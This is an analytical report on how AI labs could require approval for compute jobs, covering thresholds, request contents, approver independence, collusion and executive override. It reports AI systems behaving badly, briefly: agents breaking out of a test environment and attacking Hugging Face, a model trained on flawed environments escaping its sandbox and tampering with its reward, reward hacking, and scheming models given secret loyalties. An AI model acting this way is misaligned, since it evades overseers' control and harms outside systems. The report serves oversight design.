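BAB's exception to code review matters more to an AI lab than most of its rules. Google writes that a few cases "do not lend themselves well to human code reviews before deployment", and gives iterative development of machine-learning code and high-frequency data analysis as examples. It says alternative controls compensate for the missing review but does not name them.

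This is strong evidence against simply extending mandatory review to everything a lab runs. Google says BAB was easier to adopt because the company had most of its code in one repository, routinely reviewed code and had a largely uniform production system. If review before deployment was still impractical for machine-learning development there, a lab with newer and less uniform tools is unlikely to do better.

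But the exception covers only human review before deployment. It does not exempt machine-learning code from signed builds, restricted identities or logging. Google's default policy is to keep the readable source of a program for at least 18 months, even if the author never submitted it to the shared repository. Google does not present this as one of its compensating controls for machine learning, but it would suit research well, because a researcher could run unreviewed code and a colleague could still find out later exactly what ran.

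### Why research code changes too often

Suppose that 20 researchers each start 15 small experiments a day, and that every experiment changes a few lines of code. If each review takes ten minutes, the team needs 50 hours of reviewing a day. That would occupy more than six full-time reviewers, who would soon stop reading carefully.

Researchers would lose more time waiting for reviews than doing them. A researcher might run eight one-hour experiments in a day, choosing each after seeing the result of the one before. An hour's wait for approval before each would cut the number to four. Ordinary software teams have a milder form of this problem. SLSA gives the example of a team that merges 60 changes an hour, so the shared code changes about once a minute, and describes collecting approved changes into batches. Batching doesn't help a researcher who needs one result before writing the next change.

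Reviewers also learn less from reading research code than from reading a billing program. They can see that a line doubles one dataset's share of the training data, but usually nobody knows what the model will learn from that change, and the researcher is running the experiment to find out. BAB's default policy requires review of every setting supplied at launch, but much machine-learning research consists of changing those settings.

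### Three substitutes for reviewing every line

A lab could instead ask the second person to approve a job's limits. For example, a colleague might allow a project on long documents to use up to 50,000 accelerator-hours over two weeks, on no more than 500 chips at once. The researchers could then change their code as often as they liked, and the scheduler would stop any job that exceeded the limits. This would require one approval instead of hundreds. But the approver would know only how much computing the project will use, not what each job will do, and Barrett and colleagues distrust this sort of broad approval.

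Restricting the data and credentials a job can use works even if nobody understands its code. Barrett and colleagues recommend separate environments and credentials for testing, with limited access to sensitive data. For example, a research job might be able to read one small model and two datasets, but not reach the internet, the public service or other teams' weights. The lab must test these restrictions, because a misconfiguration can undo them, as it did in Anthropic's security tests. Even correctly configured read restrictions can't protect the best model's weights from the researchers who need them for their work.

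The third substitute is to review code before its output is promoted to production. SLSA similarly lets an organisation leave experimental branches of ordinary software unprotected and require review when code moves to a protected branch. If the 20 researchers produce one model worth promoting in a five-day week, somebody has to review the work behind that model instead of 1,500 experiments. Internal use by staff should count as promotion, because otherwise a model that the lab never releases would never be reviewed.

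This kind of review is more awkward for models than for software. A software team can rebuild a program from the reviewed code in minutes or hours, but by the time a lab reviews its training code at deployment, that code has already produced the weights. A large lab could repeat a small fine-tuning job with reviewed code, but hardly a run of several months. The reviewer would have to work from the saved code and provenance records, under some pressure not to find a fault that would waste the whole run.

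The table compares how the substitutes would handle five failures.

| Failure | Approved limits | Restricted data and credentials | Review before promotion |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person starts a very large run for a private purpose | Stops it | Does not limit its size | Comes after the computing is spent |
| An employee removes a model's safeguards by fine-tuning and uses it privately | Misses a small job | Stops it if the employee cannot read the weights | Misses a model that nobody promotes |
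| An employee trains a secret loyalty into a model meant for release | Misses a small job | Helps only if the employee's project does not need the weights | May catch it, if the reviewer examines the data |
| A researcher names the wrong dataset by mistake | Misses it | Stops it if the job cannot read that dataset | May catch it before users are affected |
| An AI agent tries to reach outside systems during a test | Limits only how long it can run | Stops it if the network restriction works | Comes too late |

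Restrictions on data and credentials cover the most cases and take up the least of researchers' time, so a lab should probably start with them. It would still need approved limits on large compute jobs, and code review before promotion to production for people whose jobs legitimately use the best weights.

The largest training runs should still go through ordinary code review. A lab starts few of them, and a day of review adds little to a run that lasts several months. A second engineer can read all the code and settings before the run begins, and any changes each time someone restarts it.

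## Choosing which compute jobs need a second approver

A lab that reviews all the code behind its largest training runs has to define "largest" and decide which smaller jobs also need a second approver. The scheduler must apply the approval threshold before a job starts, so the threshold must use only information the scheduler has by then.

A lab can borrow criteria from California's *SB 53* (2025), a law on the most advanced AI models. The law requires a state department to review its definitions every year and to prefer ones that are simple, that a developer can apply before training begins, and that outsiders can verify. An internal threshold needs the same qualities, except that a colleague of the requester, rather than an outsider, must be able to verify it.

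### Five measures of size

A job's FLOP total does not depend on which chips it runs on. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues prefer it as a trigger for restricting large training runs because it is objective and allows intervention before dangerous capabilities appear. But a scheduler doesn't have this total in advance, because it depends on how efficiently the code uses the chips.

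Accelerator-hours avoid this problem. Each job request gives the scheduler a chip count and a maximum running time, and the scheduler can stop the job when that time runs out. But chips improve, so an hour on a newer one may do several times as much work. A lab can correct for this by converting hours on every chip to hours on one reference chip, such as Nvidia's H100. An hour on a chip with 2.5 times the H100's peak speed would count as 2.5 H100-hours.

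Managers can easily understand a threshold based on cost, and lawmakers have tried using one. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, combined a FLOP threshold with a cost above $100 million at average cloud prices, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. New York's RAISE Act, a similar law, originally had a $100 million test too, but MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) reports that the final version follows California's current definition, which has no cost test. For internal approvals, a cost threshold is a problem because the same job can fall below it if rental prices drop.

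The number of chips a job uses at once determines how much it can do before anybody notices it. A US export rule of November 2026 works on this principle. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) says the rule requires a licence to supply chips for remote access by Chinese and certain other customers when the chips' combined processing capacity, in one data centre or several linked ones, exceeds a set threshold. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* puts that threshold at roughly 760 H100s. But a chip count used alone would rank a ten-minute hardware test on 2,000 chips above a month of training on 500.

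Duration is the weakest measure by itself, because a job on one chip can run for months. It is more useful for limiting how long an approval lasts. Al Ramiah and colleagues also considered memory speed and the bandwidth between chips, but judged them too complex and variable to serve as a clear trigger.

A lab should probably measure jobs mainly in accelerator-hours, set a separate limit on the number of chips a job uses at once, and calculate FLOP when it needs to compare a job with legal thresholds.

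### What 1,024 chips do in a day

The calculation has four inputs:

FLOP = chips × peak rate × utilization × seconds

The peak rate is the number of operations per second a chip can theoretically perform. Utilization is the average share of that rate that the job achieves. The European Commission (2025) gives the same formula in its guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models and uses a peak rate of 989 trillion operations per second for the H100.

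Suppose a job runs on 1,024 H100s at 40 percent utilization for one day, which is 86,400 seconds:

1,024 × (989 × 10¹²) × 0.40 × 86,400 ≈ 3.5 × 10²² FLOP

The job uses 24,576 accelerator-hours a day. At that rate, it would take 2,857 days, nearly eight years, to reach 10²⁶ FLOP. To reach it in 90 days, a lab would need about 32,500 of these chips.

Utilization is the uncertain input, and any error in it changes the result proportionally. The European Commission accepts any estimate that the provider believes is accurate to within 30 percent. For ordinary language models, it also gives a second method, which multiplies the number of parameters (the model's weights) by the number of training tokens, then by six.

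An approver can check the accelerator-hours requested against an estimate based on the model's size and training data. For example, training a model with 10 billion parameters on 1 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10²² FLOP, or about 42,000 accelerator-hours at 40 percent utilization. If the request is for 200,000 hours, the approver should ask what the rest are for.

### Why legal thresholds are too high

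California's SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. New York's amended RAISE Act uses the same figure, according to the State Senate's bill text, and so does a new Illinois law. The New York and Illinois laws both take effect on 1 January 2027 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

The EU has lower thresholds. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that more than 10²³ FLOP indicates a general-purpose model if the model can generate language, or images or video from text. Above 10²⁵ FLOP, the AI Act presumes that the model matches the most advanced ones and so poses "systemic risk". The EU's July 2026 amendments to the Act did not suspend or defer the obligations for general-purpose models, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* (2026).

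| Legal threshold | FLOP | Time for the 1,024-chip job to reach it |
|---|---|---|
| EU, general-purpose model | 10²³ | 2.9 days |
| EU, presumed systemic risk | 10²⁵ | 286 days |
| California, New York and Illinois, frontier model | 10²⁶ | 7.8 years |

If a lab required a second approver only for jobs above 10²⁶ operations, one employee could use 1,024 chips for seven years, or 30,000 chips for almost three months, without asking anyone. Even with a threshold of 10²⁵, the employee could use 1,024 chips for nine months.

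Critics of 10²⁵ as a legal threshold mostly consider it too low. Bertuzzi (2026) reports in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models may soon exceed it. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected to a proposed US cutoff at the same level and put leading models at roughly 10²⁷ (EconoTimes, *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, 2026). Both may be right about the law, which has to identify a few models and companies without burdening everyone else, but a lab's rule has to sort thousands of jobs inside one company that the law already covers.

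The legal definitions also leave out computing that an approval rule should count. The European Commission lets providers exclude evaluations, and experiments whose only product is what the staff learned. These jobs still occupy chips, and a scheduler can't verify from a job's name that the job is an evaluation.

California and New York count the compute used for later fine-tuning and other material changes along with the compute used for the original run, so a small fine-tuning job that starts from a model above 10²⁶ operations produces another model above 10²⁶. This approach is worth copying, and a lab could do so by giving every job the same classification as the weights it starts from. It could trace those weights using the record of model lineage, which shows the earlier models and training jobs each model was made from.

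Under EU rules, a company that modifies another company's model normally becomes responsible for the modified model only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute, and the European Commission says most fine-tuning falls below this. SB 1047 had a fixed fine-tuning threshold of 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which the 1,024-chip job would take more than two years to reach. Neither test would detect an employee removing a model's safeguards, though either may be a sensible way to allocate legal duties.

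### Dangerous jobs that use few chips

Such a job can be small. An employee who fine-tunes a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 million tokens, about 20,000 short conversations, would use 6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP by the six-times formula. That is roughly four accelerator-hours, and the 1,024 chips could do the arithmetic in 15 seconds. Removing a model's safeguards might take less data, and training in a secret loyalty that survives testing might take much more. Even a job a thousand times larger would use only about 4,200 accelerator-hours.

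Running a model without its safety classifiers, the separate programs that screen requests and answers for dangerous content, can take even less compute. Staff sometimes have good reason to switch them off, such as measuring how much a model knows about biological weapons. Generating a thousand long answers might take a few accelerator-hours, and a single answer could be enough to cause harm. Stix and colleagues note that models used inside a company may have different safeguards and permissions from the public versions.

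Training with live internet tools is dangerous even on a few chips, because a harmful action affects somebody else's system while the run is still going. In reinforcement learning, a model tries out actions and the software rewards those that score well, which may include the harmful ones. In Anthropic's security tests, models reached real systems through a misconfigured connection without a large training run.

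### Triggers based on inputs and destinations

A scheduler cannot detect that a job will change a model's loyalties, but it can detect that the job reads the best model's weights and writes new ones. Triggers should therefore refer to things that software can check, even though these are only rough indications of danger. A lab could start with the following:

- The job reads the weights of the lab's best models, or of any model with its safeguards removed.
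- It changes the data or reward software used for safety training.
- It runs a model with the safety classifiers off.
- It can connect to the internet, or holds credentials for systems outside the cluster.
- It writes weights to storage from which staff can release them, copy them off the cluster or open them to other teams.
- Its output will train, grade or monitor other models.

The last trigger is easy to overlook because the job may produce only text. If the lab trains its next model on that text, the model could inherit a fault or a hidden preference. Stix and colleagues are particularly concerned that labs could unknowingly automate AI research with a scheming model, one that covertly pursues its own goals.

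Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, proposes similar triggers for a hypothetical government-run project. A board would have to approve training new models and expanding a system's permissions. Technical staff would report to the leadership at regular intervals, after each set increase in "effective compute" (training compute adjusted for better algorithms), and whenever a model showed a capability on a prepared list. According to Hastings-Woodhouse, in 2025 OpenAI's safety framework required new evaluations at every doubling of effective compute, Anthropic's at every fourfold increase and Google DeepMind's at every sixfold increase.

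Al Ramiah and colleagues point out that any fixed FLOP threshold becomes too lenient over time, because better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less computing. An approval rule based on a relative measure would go out of date more slowly. For example, a lab could give its strictest review to any run it expects to exceed its best model in effective compute, however few chips the run needs.

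Input triggers can easily cover too many jobs. If 400 jobs a day fine-tune the best model, and each needs a 15-minute review, reviewers spend 100 hours a day on them. It would be better to approve a project's access to the weights once and let its members run small experiments whose output stays in isolated storage. Members would need a new approval to move the resulting weights elsewhere or to run them for anything except the project's own tests.

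### Measuring large inference runs

Thresholds designed for training jobs work badly for inference. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, while inference takes about two because it doesn't calculate changes to the weights. Chips also spend more of their time waiting for data from memory during inference.

Suppose somebody uses the same 1,024 H100s to run AI agents on a 100-billion-parameter model. Each set of eight chips holds one copy of the weights and serves 50 agents, and each agent produces 40 tokens a second. That makes 128 copies, 6,400 agents and about 22 billion tokens a day. The agents use only 4.4 × 10²¹ FLOP a day, an eighth of the training job's daily total. A FLOP threshold that stopped the training job after one day would let the agents run for eight days.

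Counting accelerator-hours would treat the two jobs equally, but it doesn't measure how much work the agents do. A more efficient model might produce ten times as many tokens on the same chips. Inference services also have no set end, so a running total would eventually cross any threshold, even if nothing important had changed.

A lab should instead limit tokens per day and the number of model copies running at once. "Copies" should mean separate agents or conversations, because counting loaded sets of weights would give only 128 in this example, rather than 6,400. Tokens indicate how much work the model does. The number of agents indicates how large a workforce one person directs, which is closer to Forethought's concern about millions of copies serving one leader.

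The public service would constantly exceed both limits. It needs its own standing approval, with a maximum capacity, so that staff don't have to ask again whenever customer traffic rises.

### A three-tier rule

The table combines these measures. The numbers are illustrative, and a lab would have to adjust them to its own cluster. A job belongs to the strictest tier that any row assigns to it.

| | No approval | One approver | Two approvers from different reporting lines |
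|---|---|---|---|
| Size of job | Up to 1,000 accelerator-hours and 500 chips at once | Above either limit, up to 100,000 accelerator-hours | Above 100,000 accelerator-hours, or expected to exceed the lab's best model in effective compute |
| Inference outside the public service | Up to 300 agents at once and 1 billion tokens a day | Up to 3,000 agents and 10 billion tokens a day | Above either limit |
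| Use of the best model's weights | Inside an approved project, with output in isolated storage | A project's first access, or moving output to another project | Output meant for release or wide internal use |
| Safety classifiers | On | Off for a named test without internet access | Off for any other purpose |
| Outside connections | None | Read-only access to a fixed list of sites | Live internet tools during training |
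| Safety-training data and reward software | Unchanged | Changed for an isolated experiment | Changed for a model meant for release or wide internal use |

The 1,024-chip training job would need one approver if it ran for four days and two if it ran for five. The 6,400 agents would need two approvers however long they ran, as would a four-hour fine-tuning job whose output was meant for release.

With two approvers, three people have to agree to a job, including the requester. Approvers in different reporting lines have no common manager below the chief executive, so only the chief executive could put pressure on both as their manager.

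The limits on single jobs also need a rolling total beside them, so that several small jobs count together.

### How much reviewing the rule creates

Suppose a lab's staff submit 5,000 jobs a day, and the 2 percent that exceed 1,000 accelerator-hours each need one approver. At 15 minutes per review, those 100 jobs take 25 reviewer-hours a day. Requiring a second approver for two of them adds half an hour. Requiring one approver for 50 smaller jobs because of what they access adds 12.5 hours, for a total of 38.

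The number of reviews at each threshold depends on how compute is distributed across jobs. The next table assumes that the 5,000 jobs request a total of 1 million accelerator-hours, most of them for a few large jobs. It counts one review per job and includes only reviews triggered by size.

| Threshold in accelerator-hours | Requests a day | Reviewer-hours a day | Share of computing reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|
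| 10,000 | 25 (0.5% of jobs) | 6.25 | 60% |
| 1,000 | 100 (2%) | 25 | 82.5% |
| 100 | 500 (10%) | 125 | 94.5% |

Lowering the threshold from 10,000 to 1,000 takes about 19 more reviewer-hours a day and covers another 22.5 percent of the computing. Lowering it again, to 100, takes 100 more hours and adds only 12 percent. A threshold of 100 would still miss the four-hour fine-tuning job, which the triggers based on inputs and destinations can catch within their 12.5 hours. A lab with spare reviewing time should therefore use it for more of these triggers before lowering the size threshold.

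Delay can grow much faster than the number of requests. Fifteen approvers who each spare three hours a day have 45 hours between them, enough for the 38 hours of work with a little slack for busy days. If the lab lowered the threshold to 100 without adding approvers, about 138 hours of work would arrive each day, so the backlog would grow by about 93 hours a day and researchers would wait longer each day.

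The real figures will vary by lab, but each lab can measure its own before it blocks any jobs. Google first ran its deployment check in a mode that only logged violations. A scheduler could similarly spend a few weeks recording which jobs each threshold would have stopped. The lab could then set the threshold according to how many jobs its approvers can review carefully, and require approval for any later change to the threshold.

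## Writing the request and choosing the approvers

When a job crosses a threshold, an approver has to decide whether it should run, usually from the request alone. If the request gives only a job name and a number of chips, the approver can do little more than trust the requester.

### Nine things a request must state

Suppose a researcher wants to fine-tune the lab's best model on legal contracts. For each field of the request, the table compares an entry that gives approvers nothing to check with one they can check.

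| Field | Too vague | Specific enough to approve |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | "Model improvement" | Find out whether training on contracts halves the number of clauses the model overlooks |
| Starting model | "Latest version" | The hash of one set of weights, with its model lineage |
| Code version | "Main branch" | One revision of the code, with all launch settings |
| Data | "Contracts" | The hash of one dataset, with its source and owner |
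| Tools | "Standard" | Code execution in a sandbox (an isolated computing environment), without internet access |
| Safeguards in force | "As usual" | The monitors and safety classifiers that will run, and who receives their alerts |
| Maximum compute | "As needed" | 6,000 accelerator-hours, on no more than 256 chips at once |
| End date | None | Friday at 18:00 |
| Destination of the output | "Team storage" | One folder that only the project's four members can read |

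The purpose matters because the approver can check every other field against it. For example, a test on contracts has no obvious need for internet access or for a copy of the weights outside the cluster.

Software should fill in as many of the other fields as it can, because the requester may not know the true answer. Anthropic found that several misconfigurations in its production systems had caused a fraction of its runs to train on models' chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. The company tries hard to avoid this because it could teach a model to hide its real reasoning. A researcher who launched one of those runs could have written on a form, in good faith, that the training excluded chain of thought.

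"As usual" is a particularly poor entry for safeguards because a lab may apply different ones to different models. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company requires monitoring of reinforcement learning and evaluations that use tools for any model at least as capable as one it calls Sol. For Astra, a stronger model, it also requires monitoring of all other tool use. Anthropic is building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker safeguards than it intends.

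### Why approval covers one specification and then expires

As with the billing fix, approval should apply only to the exact version the approver saw. If the researcher gets approval on Monday and adds a second dataset on Tuesday, the scheduler should reject the changed job. A request can still allow some variation, such as up to five restarts from the job's own saved weights, if the approver sees and agrees to the allowance.

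Approvals also need an expiry date, or unused ones will accumulate. Suppose a lab approves 150 requests a day and one in ten goes unused. About 5,500 unused approvals will be open at any time if approvals last a year, compared with 45 if they expire after three days.

A more important reason for expiry is that the facts behind an approval can change. OpenAI determined on 7 August 2026 that Astra might have critical cyber capabilities, and then added the wider monitoring requirement. Anyone who approved an Astra job in July would have relied on a lower estimate of what the model could do. Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, when the company accepts a model's risks, it records its justification and the foreseeable conditions under which that justification may no longer hold. A lab could do the same for jobs and end an approval early if, for example, a safeguard named in the request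 fails or somebody discovers a new capability in the starting model.

OpenAI had to reconsider many jobs at once in July 2026, after its agents broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI paused the use of frontier models in its research clusters for runs that could execute code or reach the internet through tools, then examined each workload to decide whether it could resume. A lab with an exact specification on file for every job could do this review much faster, since it could search for all jobs that relied on the failed safeguard.

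The expiry of an approval shouldn't destroy a long run. A three-month training job could need its approval renewed every two weeks, and if nobody renews it, the scheduler would save the weights and pause the job.

### OpenAI's proposal for safety cases

The largest runs justify a more demanding kind of request, the safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used them. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) suggested them as one way for AI developers to explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop or deploy.

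On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring labs to produce structured safety documentation, ideally a full safety case, before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. OpenAI calls a full safety case an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it will be hard to make safety arguments as rigorous for AI as they are for aviation or nuclear power.

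A safety case is an argument, backed by evidence, that the job described in the nine fields is acceptable. A lab might claim, for example, that a model cannot reach the internet during training. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes several measures that could support this claim. Staff would use versions of the model from earlier in the run to attack the sandbox, and would test every service the model could touch, including any stored copy of the internet. The case must also cover what happens if the claim is false, so OpenAI asks for live monitoring that can alert a person on call and pause the run, and for records of the agents' activity that nobody can alter.

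An approver could challenge each part of this argument, for example by asking whether the testers attacked the same version of the sandbox that the new run will use, and whether they had enough time. An approver who reads only that "the run has no internet access" is less likely to ask such questions.

IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, an article on a Chinese technology news site, describes the approval procedure. Several senior managers, including a research head or vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, review the safety case, and each can veto the run. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority safety alert within a set time, the run should pause automatically. The managers in charge of the run are accountable for the safety case and the response to any incident, and both count in their performance reviews. This gives them a reason to take the safety case seriously, but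 it could also encourage them to play down an incident.

The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the deployment of the finished model. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) also covers deployment. By then the company had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use and again before external release. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi doubted whether the September proposal would be enough but thought it would be far ahead of current practice if OpenAI implemented all of it.

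OpenAI's leaders have since proposed a similar duty for the whole industry. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), an article on a Greek technology site, companies would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards each time a model was about to pass a set capability limit. The proposal does not settle how this duty would be enforced. It would base the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. OpenAI calculates its published perplexity figures with internal code, so outsiders cannot verify them, though an approver inside the lab could rerun the calculation.

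### Comparing five kinds of approver

| Approver | Best placed to notice | Likely to miss | Pressure to approve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teammate | Faults in the code or data, or a purpose that makes no sense | Risks outside the project | Wants the project to succeed, and will need approvals in return |
| Budget owner | A job much larger than its purpose requires | A dangerous job that uses few chips | Often answers for the same project's results |
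| Security staff | Network access, credentials, or weights leaving the cluster | Harmful effects of the training data | Complaints about delay |
| Safety team | Missing safeguards, or changes to safety training | A stolen account or a wasteful job | Depends on whom the team reports to |
| Someone outside the reporting line | A request that depends on a manager's authority | Technical faults | Little, but also little reason to read carefully |

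A teammate can usually judge a request best but is the least independent approver. For jobs that need two approvers, a lab should probably pair a teammate with someone from security or safety who reports to different managers. The budget owner's agreement helps control costs but shouldn't count as one of the two approvals, because a job that removes a model's safeguards can cost almost nothing.

A company can change its reporting lines without changing its approval rule. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026) cites a *Wired* report that in July OpenAI put its safety teams under Mia Glaese, a vice-president of research whose role then expanded to cover both research and safety. The interim head of safety systems reported to her. If both reviewed a safety case under the September proposal, one approver would be the other's manager. Each would still have a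 veto, but the junior reviewer might hesitate to use hers after her manager had agreed.

OpenAI's chief research officer explained the change in a memo to staff, writing that faster training and shorter release cycles had made safety work harder to coordinate. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI’s head of ethics just quit*, safety staff who work beside researchers can find problems before the important decisions are made, while a separate team can push back against the people whose job is to make models more capable. A lab can get some of both advantages if safety staff inside a project advise on its requests and someone outside research management approves them.

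Approvers who report to different managers can still share incentives. If a security engineer and a safety researcher both receive a bonus when the next model ships on time, they have the same reason to approve a doubtful run. A lab should exclude release dates from the performance targets of anyone who approves frontier runs.

### What a second approver adds

Suppose one approver misses 30 percent of bad requests. If a second approver is equally good and makes mistakes independently, 0.30 × 0.30 = 9 percent of bad requests will get past both. Out of every 100 bad requests, the second approver therefore catches 21 of the 30 that the first one missed.

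Approvers who see the same information and work to the same deadline will tend to make the same mistakes. If each misses a share m of bad requests and the correlation between their errors is r, the share that both miss is:

m² + r × m × (1 − m)

| Correlation between errors | Bad requests that both miss |
|---|---|
| 0 | 9% |
| 0.25 | 14.3% |
| 0.5 | 19.5% |
| 1 | 30% |

At a correlation of 0.5, the second approver adds only half the improvement that an independent one would, and at a correlation of 1, the second approver adds no improvement.

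The request form can cause correlated errors among approvers. Suppose that 20 of every 100 bad requests are bad because of something the form has no field for, such as a connection to the internet. Every approver will miss those 20. If each approver also independently misses one in eight of the other 80, a single approver misses 30 in total, two miss about 21, and three miss just over 20. If the lab adds the missing field, and approvers catch these requests as readily as the others, a single approver will miss only 12 or 13, which is fewer than any number of approvers would miss with the original form.

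### k-of-n approval

A k-of-n rule requires k approvals from a pool of n eligible people, so that work can continue when one of them is away. Suppose each approver is free to review within the hour 80 percent of the time. If the rule names two people, both will be free 64 percent of the time. With a pool of three, at least two will be free 90 percent of the time, and with a pool of five, 99 percent.

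A larger pool of approvers can also weaken the rule. Suppose everyone in the pool reads the request, any two approvals are enough, and refusals have no effect. If each person independently misses 30 percent of bad requests, the share that passes is 9 percent for two-of-two, 22 percent for two-of-three and 47 percent for two-of-five. Two-of-five is worse than a single approver, who would pass 30 percent, because only two of the five people have to miss the problem.

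A lab can avoid this by having software choose two available people from the pool and by making one refusal stop the request. The refusal should stay on record if the requester resubmits the job. Two-of-five approval then has both the 99 percent availability and the 9 percent miss rate.

The veto in OpenAI's proposal is stricter still, since every reviewer has to agree. Three independent reviewers who each miss 30 percent of bad requests would together let through only 2.7 percent. But if each wrongly refused 10 percent of good requests, together they would hold up 27 percent of them. A lab can accept that rate for a few frontier runs a year, but not for hundreds of jobs a day.

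### Evidence on how well reviewers perform

No published study measures how often approvers catch bad compute requests, so the best evidence comes from code review. That evidence suggests a 30 percent miss rate may be optimistic for subtle faults. *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?* (Braz, Fregnan and colleagues, 2021) reports an online experiment in which 146 participants received code with a common security flaw. Sixty of them, or 41 percent, could not find it even after a warning that it was there. For *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Security Code Review*, Edmundson and colleagues (2013) hired 30 developers to review a small web application. None found every known vulnerability, and more experienced developers were not reliably better.

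Field studies suggest that how reviewers take part matters as well as whether a review happens. In *The Impact of Code Review Coverage and Code Review Participation on Software Quality*, McIntosh, Kamei and colleagues (2014) studied three large open-source projects and estimated that low review coverage was associated with up to two additional defects per component after release, and low reviewer participation with up to five. These are correlations, and a neglected component might have had more defects anyway.

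DORA, a Google research programme that surveys software organisations, reported in *Accelerate State of DevOps 2019* that companies requiring a board or senior manager outside the team to approve significant changes were 2.6 times more likely to be among the lowest performers. It found no evidence that this approval led to fewer failed changes. The data are self-reported, and struggling companies may add approvals in response to failures. The survey also measured ordinary software faults and speed, so it provides little evidence about malicious insiders. The finding is a good reason to rely on teammates to catch technical faults and to reserve outside approvers for jobs where independence matters.

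Anthropic's review of its reinforcement-learning environments is closer to a compute approver's decisions. An environment is a practice task for a model, together with its tools and the software that scores the result. If the scoring is flawed, a model may learn to exploit the flaw instead of doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. By spring 2026, Anthropic was producing environments faster than it could vet them. Automated monitors flagged suspicious ones, but a person had to judge each flag.

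In April, Anthropic froze all changes to its production environments for roughly a month. It rebuilt the review process and required every repaired environment to pass certification again before entering another training run. During the freeze, it flagged over 10 percent of the environments in production for problems including reward hacking, broken tasks and misconfiguration. Either earlier checks had missed these problems or the problems had arisen since, and either is a reason to make approvals expire.

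Human reviewers also dismissed some correct flags as false positives, which left flawed environments in training longer. Anthropic gives no figure for how often this happened. It is tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag. A lab could also require two people to agree to each dismissal, since dismissing a flag amounts to approving the environment.

Training on many flawed scoring programs can make a model behave dangerously, even if a reviewer might regard each flaw as a minor bug. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 environments that earlier models had exploited or that its reviewers had found exploitable. In simulations, the model broke out of its sandbox, attacked other systems and tampered with its own reward. Anthropic's production models, trained with more protection against such flaws, did not behave this badly in the same cybersecurity simulations. Because the experiment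 concentrated many bad environments in one training run, it doesn't show how much harm one wrongly dismissed flag would do.

### Collusion between requester and approver

The miss rates above apply only to honest approvers, since a dishonest one will approve the request however clear the form is. Forethought recommends that several people review all code used to develop a model, but notes that two people could still conspire to write and approve code that gives the model a secret loyalty.

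Collusion appears to be common among the employee frauds that investigators uncover. The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners' *Occupational Fraud 2022* analysed 2,110 cases of employees defrauding their employers. One person acted alone in 42 percent of cases, with a median loss of $57,000. Two people took part in 20 percent, with a median loss of $145,000, and three or more in 38 percent, with a median loss of $219,000.

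Requiring a second person could still be useful despite these figures. If such a rule stops most lone offenders, a larger share of the remaining frauds will involve accomplices. The cases also come from a survey of fraud examiners and include only frauds that somebody discovered. But the figures suggest that a lab shouldn't assume two employees will never collude, particularly when the potential gain is large.

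Choosing approvers at random makes it harder for a requester to get approval from an accomplice. Suppose 1 percent of employees would knowingly approve a malicious job. A pool of 50 people has a 39 percent chance of containing at least one such person, and a requester who can choose the approver needs only one. If software picks the approver at random, the chance of getting an accomplice is 1 percent for each request. The requester could submit again after a refusal, so repeated or withdrawn requests should go to the security team.

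### When a senior person sets the rule aside

In a management override, a senior person uses their authority to bypass a control. Unlike an emergency override, it follows no agreed procedure. An executive might order an approver to agree, replace one who refuses, or use a personal account that is exempt from the rule.

The fraud examiners named an override of existing controls as the main weakness in 20 percent of their cases. The median loss was $337,000 when the offender was an owner or executive and $50,000 when it was an ordinary employee. Privacy Security Academy's *AI Threats Proven Defenses* (2026), a training guide with no data of its own, warns that payment controls fail as soon as a senior officer demands a quick bypass. It recommends that the chief executive publicly support the procedure and that employees be allowed to delay a payment without penalty if they suspect impersonation.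 Approvers of compute jobs need the same protection, since an urgent message that appears to come from the chief executive may be from an impersonator.

An override at an AI lab may look like an ordinary decision about deadlines. DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn't Doing Enough About Security*, which carries a *New York Times* investigation, reports that two employees told top executives months before the attack on Hugging Face that they were concerned OpenAI was not monitoring new models properly during tests. Executives replied that the tests had to proceed as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. The account relies on messages the newspaper saw and on unnamed employees, and OpenAI said that it takes such concerns seriously. The article doesn't describe either employee as having a veto, and executives could easily set a warning aside.

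Forethought wants safeguards to work even against senior executives, because executives might already have, or could demand, the permissions needed to access unrestricted models or give models secret loyalties. A lab could begin by denying executives the technical permissions to start jobs, read weights or approve their own requests. An executive would then have to involve an employee, who might refuse or report the order.

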